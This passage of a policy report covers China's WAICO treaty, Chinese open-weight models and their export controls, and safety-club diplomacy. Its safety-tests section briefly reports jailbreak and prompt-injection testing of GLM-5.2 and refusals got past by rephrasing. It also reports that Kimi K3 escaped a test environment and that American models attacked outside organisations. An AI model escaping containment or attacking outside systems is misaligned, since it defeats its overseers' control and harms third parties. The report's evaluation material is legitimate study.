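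On safety, the plan asks governments to assess risks promptly, manage AI systems according to their type and level of risk, and build a system for testing them. Countries would share information about threats and prepare a joint response to emergencies. The plan also calls for research into safer and more explainable models, and for ways of tracing AI services to prevent misuse. A safety club could adopt most of this, but it would have to make the rules enforceable. The plan does not specify which models are dangerous enough to need testing, who should test them, or what should happen when a model fails.

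The plan is more specific about open source. It proposes that countries build international open-source communities and secure platforms, share technical documentation, and let non-sensitive technology circulate freely. It also calls for safety standards in these communities. Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open-weight models, so their government has both a commercial and a diplomatic interest in these provisions.

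The plan calls for faster construction of clean power, networks, data centres and computing capacity, with common technical standards for computing power and particular attention to the Global South. The Pax Silica Declaration covers much of the same infrastructure, but its signatories want to buy it from reliable suppliers, whereas under the Chinese plan countries should develop AI according to their own conditions.

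The plan calls for developing technical standards through existing bodies, including the International Telecommunication Union and the International Organization for Standardization. This is evidence against China already planning a separate standards system in 2025. But a group like WAICO could help China gather support for its proposals before those bodies decide on them.

To build capacity, the plan suggests training, joint laboratories, shared datasets and events that match technology suppliers with buyers. It also proposes platforms through which countries would recognise one another's safety evaluations, which is the closest it comes to the certification scheme of Trager and colleagues. China's privacy law contains a similar commitment to mutual recognition, but this has produced no arrangement with the EU.

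### How the organisation works

Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, examines the WAICO agreement article by article. Under Article 2, WAICO's purposes are to develop human-centred AI that is available to all, expand cooperation, narrow the gap between countries with and without AI, and address risks together. Article 3 limits WAICO to civilian AI. WAICO's functions include matching members' needs with what other members can supply, coordinating national strategies, rules and technical standards, and encouraging open-source development.

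WAICO has a Council, which makes decisions, and a Secretariat, which carries them out. The Council meets in full session once a year and considers geographical balance when electing its chairperson. According to SESEC, the Council can also grant observer status to any non-member state or intergovernmental organisation, so the United States or India could take part without joining if the Council agreed.

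The Council tries to reach consensus. If it fails, a proposal needs two-thirds of the members present and voting, at a meeting attended by at least two-thirds of all members. With 29 members, the smallest valid meeting has 20, and a proposal would need 14 votes if everyone there voted. Magliveras says 13, which is slightly less than two-thirds. With 38 members, the smallest meeting would have 26 and a proposal would need 18 votes. Magliveras mentions no veto for China, and it would need to persuade other members to pass anything.

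The agreement takes effect after only three ratifications. Magliveras warns that with three members, two could hold a meeting and a single vote could carry a decision. That would happen only if the other member abstained, because one of two votes is not a majority. His worry is still reasonable, because if China and Russia are among the first three members, they could approve the rules of procedure over the third member's objection, before Brazil or Indonesia has a vote.

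Members will pay annual contributions on a scale based on that of the Universal Postal Union, a UN agency that sorts its members into ten classes plus one for the least developed. The scale may also reflect each country's level of development and ability to pay. WAICO can accept money from companies, individuals, other governments and international organisations if the Council approves and the money does not distort WAICO's aims. It can also earn revenue from joint projects. Under these rules, China or a Chinese company could give WAICO much more than China's assessed share, which might bring influence that the voting rules do not provide.

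### What members have to do

Magliveras describes no requirement for members to test, license or report on AI systems. He also mentions no rule against belonging to other groups, and Kazakhstan belongs to both WAICO and Pax Silica. Article 10 opens membership to every state without listing criteria, although the Council must approve each application. A departing member must give at least a year's notice and pay what it owes.

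WAICO therefore sets no safety or alliance conditions for membership. Joining has almost none of the drawbacks that the swing states faced in the invented example near the start of this report, so a government might sign even if it expected little in return. This makes the number of signatories poor evidence of how much influence China has gained.

Magliveras thinks WAICO might later produce binding principles or guidelines without another treaty. But the functions he lists are to coordinate and promote rules rather than impose them, and a government that disliked a new rule could withdraw the following year.

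### Who has signed and who has ratified

The table uses SESEC's list of members, which places Russia in Asia. Of the eight later signatories, Dominica signed on 30 July and the other seven a day later, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30 or 31 July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
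| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Republic of the Congo, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Americas | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

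These are 37 countries, but on 9 November Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, referred to 38 founding members (Yicai, 2026) without naming the additional one.

SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the first 37 countries have nearly half of the world's territory and population. By current figures, they have closer to 40 percent of the world's population, and more than two-fifths of those people live in China.

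China was the first country to ratify the agreement. Its legislature approved it on 6 November (Beijing Daily, 2026). Russia's government accepted the agreement on 18 November and instructed its foreign ministry to notify China (Vesti, 2026). As the depositary, China keeps the treaty and receives such notices.

As of December 2026, only these two approvals are publicly confirmed, one short of the three the agreement needs. Klerk.ru (2026), a Russian business site, reports that the agreement would take effect on 26 November. The site gives the same date for the Russian decree accepting the agreement, so it may have confused the two. WAICO probably does not legally exist yet, although China's economic planning agency said in early November that it was working to get the organisation running.

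### Training, technology and the reasons for joining

Most of the founders' public statements support the view that WAICO is a development forum. Kazakhstan said in a draft it published for comment before the signing that it wanted to narrow its technological gap and gain access to an international platform for exchanging good practice and building AI capacity (Zakon.kz, 2026). According to Caixin Global's AI-generated summary of the Shanghai conference, President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev also offered to host WAICO's Central Asian office, and Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, asked for broader access to advanced models and computing power.

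Russia wanted to sell technology as well as receive it. Deputy prime minister Dmitry Grigorenko told Interfax (2026) that Russia was one of the few countries with its own large language models, and that joining the organization would help it promote Russian products abroad. He also called for transparent rules on "extraterritorial technologies", presumably a complaint about American companies or American law.

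The motives of Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa are harder to establish. The Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) says Indonesia sent its coordinating minister for economic affairs to sign. A photograph caption in Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026) identifies Brazil's representative as Esther Dweck, the minister for management and innovation in public services. Both choices suggest an interest in using AI in the economy and government, but a minister's portfolio is weak evidence of a country's motives. All three countries have joined China in objecting to Europe's carbon charge, so they may simply value a forum that rich Western countries do not run.

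An Asian diplomat told Reuters that China had made inroads in Southeast Asia through AI capacity building, and that it presents itself as speaking for countries left behind in AI. Seven members of ASEAN, the region's main political group, are listed as signatories. Thailand is not, although its prime minister spoke at the conference and welcomed China's participation in a Thai platform for sharing intelligence on cross-border crime.

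The benefits announced so far are modest and do not depend on membership. Xi promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, or roughly eight a year for each country if divided equally among about 130. He also promised a weather-warning system for 30 countries and AI application centres with regional groups including the African Union, the Arab League and BRICS. A developing country can therefore hope for Chinese training without signing the WAICO agreement, just as Indonesia can get better ports without joining Pax Silica.

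This weakens the simplest development explanation, that states join to get training. More plausibly, some states expect members to receive better offers later, and others want a say in how WAICO spends its money. Signing is also an easy favour to a major trading partner.

India could benefit from the planned centres without joining WAICO, because it belongs to BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, which China and Russia lead. Financial Express' *What is WAICO?* describes WAICO as a counterweight to Pax Silica, which India had already joined. That may be one reason India stayed out, but it cannot be the only one, because Kazakhstan joined both. India also has a long-running border dispute with China and little reason to strengthen an organisation that Beijing leads.

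Many other governments attended the conference but did not sign. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) reports that official representatives from 102 countries and international organisations attended. Magliveras expects the EU to stay out permanently because its AI Act already sets binding rules. This reason is not very convincing, since WAICO has no rules that conflict with the act and China has binding AI rules of its own. European governments more likely doubt they would gain anything from joining an organisation that China designed and hosts.

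### How WAICO relates to the United Nations

China presents WAICO as support for the UN. One of WAICO's functions under Article 3 is to promote convergence with the UN's work on AI, and SESEC says the organisation's priorities include helping to carry out the UN's Global Digital Compact. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the signing. According to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), he called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 Initiative and said that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI.

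His approval makes it harder to describe WAICO as an attack on the UN. But Xinhua is a Chinese state agency and quotes only a few of his sentences. Caixin Global's summary suggests that he was also promoting UN projects, including a planned fund for AI development, so he had good reason to attend whether or not he thought WAICO was necessary.

WAICO is outside the UN system, although the 2023 Initiative had supported discussing an AI institution within it. This arrangement gives China a permanent headquarters in Shanghai, more influence over the organisation's design, and members who chose to join. However, 38 countries have signed the WAICO agreement, while more than 140 co-sponsored China's UN resolution, which the US supported.

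The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance held its first session in July 2026, but Magliveras sees no prospect of it producing a binding treaty. He thinks the UN could hardly ignore the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) if WAICO developed detailed rules first. WAICO could then complement the UN by doing work the UN has failed to do, while also giving China more control over what the UN discusses.

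At the UN dialogue the week before the Shanghai signing, American officials had argued that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, while Chinese officials had offered their country's cheap open-source models as a way to reduce inequality. Neither side emphasized testing dangerous models, so the disagreement was not really over whether to have safety rules.

### Whether WAICO is becoming a rival pole

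The Zhongjiao Open Source Innovation Research Institute, a Chinese research group, argues most directly that WAICO is a rival pole. According to the summary in China Policy's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai*, the institute contrasts an open, development-minded path centred on WAICO with an American path of export controls and exclusive groups. Guangming Daily similarly contrasts China's open platform with the technological "small circles" of certain countries.

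The institute's account is unreliable in places. It credits WAICO with a dedicated fund for training and computing infrastructure and with work on classifying the risks of large models, but Magliveras mentions neither in his reading of the agreement. It also attributes export controls on model weights to the White House AI action plan, but its threshold of 10^26 training operations comes from the abandoned Diffusion Rule. The institute also lists areas where it thinks the two sides could cooperate, beginning with AI that could help someone make biological weapons.

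Technical standards are the more serious reason to think that WAICO could consolidate a bloc. Chinese officials usually emphasise capacity building for the Global South, but RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a communications group of former Soviet states, lists harmonising technical standards first among WAICO's functions. SESEC describes WAICO as an alternative to existing rules and asks whether members with little technology of their own will adopt Chinese standards in practice.

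This could happen without anyone imposing a rule. Suppose WAICO trains Kenyan civil servants on Chinese models, helps the government find a Chinese supplier, and then recommends technical standards that the supplier already meets. Each step would be voluntary and probably useful, but switching to an American system would become more expensive. Pillot makes a similar argument about Pax Silica and Europe. But WAICO has not yet published any standards that could have this effect.

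The membership also makes a disciplined bloc unlikely for now. Only seven of the 11 BRICS countries are signatories, although some commentators see WAICO as an offshoot of BRICS, according to Magliveras. The signatories include close partners of China, such as Laos and Pakistan, and countries with strong Western ties, such as Kenya and Brazil. China also has trouble supplying them with chips, the most important input. Analysts told Reuters that power in AI consists of access to chips, the ability to train models, access to finished models, and influence over standards, and that the United States still dominates much of this. WAICO can help China with models and standards, but its members still need American chips to train the most capable systems.

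A country could therefore use WAICO for training and Chinese models while relying on American companies for computing power. This would add ties to China without removing ties to the United States, so it would not by itself consolidate the blocs. However, if Washington sent its draft letter about conflicting initiatives, a WAICO member might lose American cooperation even though China had not asked it to give up anything.

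## Chinese open-weight models as an alternative to conditional access

A government can use China's AI models without joining WAICO. Companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai publish the weights of many of their strongest models, and anyone can download them. For a state that dislikes a safety club's terms, these models are probably the most important part of its alternative to joining.

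Chinese open-weight models trail the best American models by several months, and a country still needs chips to run them. In October 2026, the Chinese government proposed export controls that could cover the largest Chinese open-weight models.

### Why a club cannot attach conditions to a published model

Anthropic could disable Fable 5 worldwide in June because the model ran on servers it controlled. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that a developer who releases a model's weights permanently loses the ability to withdraw it, monitor its users or ban them. Users can also remove the safeguards. A club's hold over its members depends partly on the threat to end their access, but that threat does not apply to weights a ministry has already downloaded.

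A foreign user needs no American licence to use a Chinese open-weight model. Cheung and Wang (2026) point out in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that Washington has no legal tool for controlling published weights. Chinese legal scholars have noticed that uploading a model to Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, counts as publication under American law. By July 2026 the discussion in Washington had moved toward banning open models by country of origin. A club that adopted such a ban would impose an alliance condition, and the ban would not affect copies outside its members' territory.

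A Chinese model can still give China some influence over the countries that adopt it. Cheung and Wang quote Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor, who expects these countries to accept Chinese technical standards as well, and calls this "using technology to carry rules". The models also come with political restrictions. According to Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, some foreign companies tried and failed to remove pro-government bias from a DeepSeek model, while others did not try. Under some of the newest licences, Moonshot and Alibaba seek a share of revenue from other companies that host their largest models. None of this requires a government to regulate AI or change its suppliers.

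### Chips, hosting and support

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the weights fill 2.8 terabytes. An Nvidia H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so it takes 20 chips just to load the model. Webster (2026) estimates in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the most capable models can need millions of dollars of hardware to run at full capacity.

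A government could afford twenty chips for one ministry. That is far below the roughly 1,700 a year that the Diffusion Rule would have let each buyer import outside the country caps, so a country under limits designed to keep it from training frontier models could still run one. Serving millions of people takes many more chips. *A view from DC*, a column from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, notes that publishing weights moves this cost from China to the countries that use the models.

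Many countries lack the hardware to run large open-weight models. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites research that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the processors AI needs. China and the United States had 49 such regions between them, and the rest of the world had 52. A country without any can run a smaller model on ordinary servers or rent access to a large one from a company abroad. Renting brings back the risk of a cut-off, because the hosting company can refuse a customer even if the model's developer cannot.

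The need for support also limits open-weight models as an alternative. A bank that downloads a model has to secure it, adapt it and replace it when it goes out of date, or pay someone to do so. Chinese developers hope to sell these services. Alibaba runs a large cloud business, and Z.ai offers its models through Amazon Web Services. If a state pays a Chinese company for hosting, Beijing could use that tie as leverage, whereas a state that only downloaded the weights can keep using them if relations with China break down.

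### The gap to the best closed models

The research institute Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index of general capability. In May 2026 it reported that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on the index, which is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The estimate is rough. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April, and GPT-5.5, released three days later, scored 158.2, but their margins of error overlap.

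AISI's analysis in July covered only cyberattack skills. Its researchers gave each model 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and ran longer tests on simulated networks with no active defenders. On the short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched models released four months before it. On a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI considers the longer tests weaker evidence because it had fewer of them.

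The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the same model. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model's general abilities were similar to those of one released six months earlier. Epoch AI's findings page, *Open-weight models*, adds an October estimate for Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3.

| Estimate | Ability | Open model tested | Lag in months |
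| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Best open models since January | 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | About 4 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |

These figures do not show a clear trend. AISI found that the cyber gap had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months it measured through most of 2025. But Epoch AI's estimate of the general gap was slightly larger in May 2026 than in October 2025, when it was about three months. AISI also warned that its result did not predict whether open models would match the large jump in cyber skills that two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April. GLM-5.3 came out in August, so a lag of six to seven months puts it at the level of early 2026, before that jump.

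Public tests may also overstate the performance of open models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public benchmarks underestimate how far open models lag by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. However, private tests often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, which may degrade their performance and make the gap look larger.

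How much a lag of a few months matters depends on the task. A school that wants a tutoring program, or a tax office that wants to summarise letters, can use a six-month-old model almost as well as the newest one. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in the industry newsletter *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding jobs that made Anthropic's models profitable. A bank trying to find weaknesses in its software before attackers do needs the newest model, because attackers may soon have an open one that is almost as good. A club would therefore have more to offer in cyber defence than in ordinary office work.

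### Whether American controls pushed China toward openness

In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) examined how developers reacted to American policy. They counted "forks", developers' copies of code repositories on GitHub, around four events: the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, the chip controls of that October, and the tighter controls of October 2023 and December 2024. They measured changes in forks of language-model repositories relative to the week before each event, using other repositories as a comparison group.

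Across the four events, weekly forks (copies of a repository) rose by 143 per thousand repositories among Chinese developers and by 12 among American ones. The difference was greatest around the export controls. After 2022, Chinese researchers also shifted toward techniques that save computing power, such as compressing models.

The evidence for this pattern, which critics of exclusion would expect, is weak. Jin and colleagues inferred each developer's country from the time of day, counting forks made up to hour 17 as Chinese and later ones as American. If these are hours in Universal Time, which GitHub's public records use, the "Chinese" period includes the whole working day in India and most of Europe, and the morning in New York. The period also covers 18 of the 24 hours, so the "Chinese" group probably had more forks to begin with, and the same percentage rise would add more forks to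 it than to the American group.

Other events could explain part of the rise. DeepSeek released its V3 model in late December 2024, less than four weeks after the last of the four events, and Chinese developers would have had reason to copy language-model code even without the controls. They also adopted American open models extensively, so a rise in forks may not mean more use of Chinese models. Jin and colleagues claim only an association between the controls and the growth of open AI.

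Chinese companies' own explanations suggest several reasons for releasing open models. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* describes how Chinese labs hurried to build language models after the chip controls and the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022, often starting from Meta's open models. Z.ai's flagship model was still closed in 2024. Li Zixuan, the company's product director, said it later chose openness because it saw how famous DeepSeek became by publishing R1, and because Americans would not trust a Chinese company's online service. Webster adds that companies short of chips struggle to serve users while training the next model. The chip controls therefore probably contributed, but the desire for fame and Americans' mistrust would have favoured openness even without them.

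### Who uses the models

Cheung and Wang report that downloads of Chinese open models passed those of American ones for the first time in 2025. They also report that developers have made more than 100,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen, the largest such family on Hugging Face. That figure comes from research by the USCC, a US congressional commission that published *Two Loops* (2026), a paper on China's open-model strategy.

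There is much less information about particular regions. Singapore's national AI programme built a recent model on Qwen, and *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) describes Indian businesses using models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. Cheung and Wang describe uptake across Africa and Latin America as quick but give no figures for any country. There is even less public evidence on the Gulf. Stanford HAI urges governments to base policy on a detailed understanding of how people use these models, which the available counts do not provide.

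Download counts don't measure how much a model is used. One copy may serve a whole ministry, while an automated system may download the same file a thousand times. Traffic shares count visits to a company's website or app, so they miss copies running on users' own machines. A Kenyan university running DeepSeek's weights has an alternative that nobody can withdraw, whereas someone in Nairobi using DeepSeek's app relies on a Chinese company every day.

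The best evidence by sector comes from the United States. Jin and colleagues searched the titles and abstracts of scientific papers and found that American and Chinese researchers mention Chinese open models at broadly similar rates, and that researchers at American companies also mention them. But Qwen and DeepSeek are almost absent from US patents, where ChatGPT, Claude and Meta's LLaMA appear often.

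Jin and colleagues think lawyers and compliance rules discourage companies from naming Chinese models in patents, so the patents understate commercial use. This is plausible, but companies may also avoid the models in products they intend to sell. Timing also matters, because the patent office usually publishes applications about 18 months after filing, and the strongest Chinese models are newer than that. It isn't possible to tell from the patents which explanation is right.

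Singapore and India belong to Pax Silica, yet developers in both countries build on Chinese models. Using these models, like joining WAICO, does not require cutting ties to the United States. Chinese open-weight models can therefore weaken a club without consolidating a Chinese bloc, as long as the club allows its members to use them.

### Safety tests of Chinese models

CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers. It first sent the model 30 openly malicious requests about cyberattacks, and the model refused most of them, even when the testers used known tricks for bypassing safeguards. CAISI then gave it ten tasks that involved building working attacks from known software flaws, without stating a malicious purpose, and the model refused none of them. The model also answered sensitive questions about biology much more often than the American models did.

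Other results were better for Z.ai. In a hijacking attack, someone hides instructions in an email or document so that an AI agent reading it will work for the attacker. None of 31 public hijacking attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2. It also resisted attacks tailored to it for longer than other open models did, though not for as long as the American closed models.

CAISI compared the bare weights with American products that had their developers' extra filters switched on. Z.ai's own online service might have done better. The comparison is still reasonable for a club, since foreign users download the bare weights. If anything, it favors GLM-5.2, because CAISI left in place the model's built-in refusals, which a determined user could remove. The biology test is also limited because it measured whether the model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct.

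CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also promotes American AI exports, so foreign governments may suspect it of bias. CAISI's finding on cyber skills closely matches AISI's, which should reassure them somewhat. AISI met few refusals when it tested DeepSeek V4-Pro, and its testers got past them by asking again.

In October 2026 independent researchers at Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to turn security fixes for the Firefox browser, which were public but had not yet reached users, into working attacks on six releases, at about $1,000 each. The same abilities help defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that such tools could stop millions of other attacks. Papadatos, a critic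 quoted in the article, calls this overstated because a hospital cannot change tactics in a week, as criminals can.

A developer's ability to switch off a closed model does not by itself make the model safe. Infobae's *Alibaba, Tencent y Moonshot AI quitaron a sus nuevos modelos de IA* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 escaped from its test environment during British testing but did not try to break into other companies' websites. Closed American models did attack outside organisations in the summer's incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic. Unlike the developer of an open-weight model, however, the two companies could restrict their models afterwards.

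### Whether restricting access makes AI less safe

Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restrictions can undermine the safety they are meant to protect. If a country cannot get advanced AI through supervised channels, its companies and agencies will use unsupervised ones. They may smuggle chips, run models in secret or turn to suppliers outside Western regulation. Regulators would then know less about how people were using AI. He adds that the usual objection to open models, that users can remove their safeguards, also applies to closed models that customers can retrain. In one experiment, researchers undid the safety training of both kinds with as few as ten examples, and doing so through OpenAI's service cost less than $0.20.

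His evidence supports only part of this. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million of Nvidia chips, which shows that people evade controls but not that the controls increased the total danger. He also cites a survey in which 69 percent of organisations suspected or knew that employees were using banned AI tools. The tools were public services such as chatbots, and employers had banned them, so the survey is weak evidence of what a country would do if a club refused it access.

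The argument is strongest against a club that offers outsiders nothing. Gomes objects to restriction "without governed alternatives", and he expects a subsidised, supervised cloud service to keep more users where regulators can see them. O'Keefe's benefit-sharing would be one such alternative. Gomes also wants chips that can record large training runs and prove how their owners are using them, overseen by an international body somewhat like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Whoever controlled the chip supply could make these features a condition of sale, so his remedy needs much of the leverage a club would have.

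Supporters of a club can reply that it can influence future open models without controlling the weights, because access to chips limits how quickly better ones appear. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports that Moonshot rents much of its computing power abroad. The company expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if the American rule of November 2026 cuts off that access entirely. Z.ai's next flagship is also late, partly because American companies have become better at stopping rivals from training on their models' answers. These accounts come from unnamed sources and are partly forecasts. In the same month, Z.ai released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, which it says performs as well as models three or four times its size.

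A wider gap between American and Chinese models would make club access more valuable. But scarce chips are one reason Chinese companies publish their weights, so tighter chip controls could delay Chinese models without making them less open. A club that gave more foreign users access to American models would also have to stop some of them from collecting the models' answers to train a rival model.

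A club could also regulate hosting companies and the use of models in large markets. Its members could require tests before anyone sells hospitals or banks a service built on a powerful model, whatever the model's origin. Chinese models could meet this safety condition. The rule would have to cover the finished service, because removing a model's safeguards takes so little computing power that a threshold based on training compute would not detect the change. It would also have to cover open models explicitly, which the White House's voluntary testing framework reportedly does not.

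None of these measures would affect someone running a small model at home. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware match the performance of frontier models within about a year. A club could delay dangerous abilities and keep them out of commercial services, but it would need other defences by the time those abilities reached private computers.

### Limits on open release in China

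Chinese officials have also been considering limits on overseas access to China's top AI models. The Next Web's *China weighs curbing overseas access to its top AI models* describes talks in mid-2026 between the commerce ministry and Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. On 16 October the ministry proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that a company would need a licence to export a model's weights if the model passed any of three thresholds: 10^26 training operations, two trillion parameters, or a place in the global top ten on measures such as performance or usage.

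No Chinese model had reached the first threshold by then, but four had passed the second, including Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max. The first threshold matches the Diffusion Rule's, and the ministry acknowledged drawing on international practice.

China's draft export controls do not ban open release. Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* quotes the ministry as saying that technology already public is exempt and that open-source development will receive licences automatically. While the draft is pending, companies must already register covered exports. By 22 October, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) reports that an account linked to state television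 said companies could carry on "as usual". However, the government could later stop granting licences automatically.

The draft would ban exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. Companies have begun to adjust. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive cyber abilities of their newest models before release, and that Alibaba launched its latest flagship without publishing the weights. Alibaba's reasons may have been commercial, since it had kept an earlier flagship closed and then returned to open release. The cyber reductions look more like a response to risk. Supporters of a club want convergence to produce this kind of result, which in this case came about without a club.

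Webster expects officials to restrict open release only when the security risks outweigh the economic and reputational benefits. He thinks Beijing may also expect the worst dangers to appear in the United States first, giving it time to react, because Chinese models trail American ones.

AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) notes that the draft does not cover access through online services. If Beijing eventually held back the weights of its best models and sold only access to them, a state that had already downloaded Kimi K3 would still have that model, but to use a later one it might have to depend on a Chinese company that could cut it off.

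## Admitting China to a safety club or building one without it

The founders of an AI safety club would have to decide early whether to invite China, because the governments present at the start will shape the rules. Governments have tried both approaches. The AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in England in 2023 included China, while the network of government AI safety institutes launched in 2024 did not. These forums can show whether China will join safety work and what other governments gain or lose by including it. Because neither controlled access to chips, models or markets, they can't show how China would respond to a club's benefits.

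### The summits that included China

*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, a Carnegie Endowment study (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), reports that the British government, which hosted the first summit, considered China's presence critical and invited it despite considerable controversy. China, the United States, 26 other countries and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledged that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. Several Chinese experts also contributed to the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence that Britain commissioned and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led.

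Later hosts also let China take part.

| Summit | Host | China's part | Main result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Britain | Signed the declaration | Joint statement on catastrophic risk |
| Seoul, May 2024 | South Korea and Britain | Attended the ministers' meeting but did not sign their statement | Developers' promises to set risk thresholds for their models |
| Paris, February 2025 | France, with India as co-chair | Signed the statement, which the United States and Britain refused to sign | Broad statement on inclusive and sustainable AI |
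| New Delhi, February 2026 | India | Endorsed the declaration, as did the United States | Voluntary declaration, mostly about spreading AI's benefits |

The summits paid less attention to catastrophic risk over time, but it is hard to blame China for this. In Paris, US Vice President JD Vance told the other governments that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future.

The promises developers made in Seoul spread to China. Zhipu.AI, now called Z.ai, signed them at the time. In December 2024 an industry alliance guided by China's industry ministry released a domestic version, which 17 companies signed, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. Two more Chinese companies signed the original promises in Paris in February 2025. This is convergence in wording, and the promises would matter more if a company had delayed or changed a release because of them. When Tencent and Moonshot reduced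 the cyber abilities of their newest models in 2026, the government's proposed export ban was a more likely cause than the promises.

### The institutes' network that left China out

Britain and the United States announced the first two government AI safety institutes at Bletchley, and other governments followed. In 2024 the United States brought these bodies together in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and became its first chair. The founding members were the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the EU.

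China had no national institute to send when the members first met in San Francisco that November, but neither did Kenya, so this can't fully explain China's absence. The network also grew out of a statement that a smaller group of leaders had signed in Seoul without China, which suggests the United States wanted to start with governments it already worked with.

In the network's first joint exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes led tests of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta. The tests covered its general knowledge, its tendency to make things up, and its performance in several languages. Excluding China protected very little information, since anyone there could download the model and run similar tests. Excluding China would protect more if the members tested a closed model for its ability to help build weapons.

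Like-minded governments may also stop agreeing after they found a club. President Trump took office two months after the San Francisco meeting, and the American institute's director soon resigned. The government later renamed the institute CAISI, dropping "safety" from the name. Of the $11 million the United States had committed to the network, $3.8 million was to come through an aid agency that the new administration largely dismantled.

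### China's safety association and its limits

China presented its counterpart to these institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), at an event alongside the Paris summit. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, announced it publicly. The association's Chinese name puts "development" before "safety". Its leading figures include Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award (the top prize in computer science), and Xue Lan, an adviser to the State Council.

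CnAISDA is a coalition of existing universities, laboratories and ministry research centres. When Singer and colleagues studied it in 2025, it appeared to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own, and its address and telephone number were at Tsinghua University. Its British counterpart had over 100 full-time staff and a budget of £50 million a year. CnAISDA's main function was to represent China abroad, and its exact relationship to the government was unclear. It did not test models itself, but several members did, though the quality of their methods was sometimes uncertain.

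The study's account of CnAISDA's origins is useful evidence for admitting China. Some Chinese scientists had worried about catastrophic risks since the late 2010s. The Bletchley summit gave them standing, and the new British and American institutes gave them a model to copy. By 2024 rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai were competing to become the Chinese equivalent. The researchers interviewed dozens of people and surveyed hundreds of documents, so their sequence of events is probably right. Motives are harder to establish, but the researchers think the government backed CnAISDA largely because it wanted a place in international discussions, and that its priority was still economic growth.

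China may have created a safety body partly to get into meetings. If it did, a club has some influence over China, but that influence may produce only what the meetings require. Britain asked its guests at Bletchley to send delegates and sign a declaration, and China later created an association well suited to sending delegates and signing declarations.

### The case for building without China

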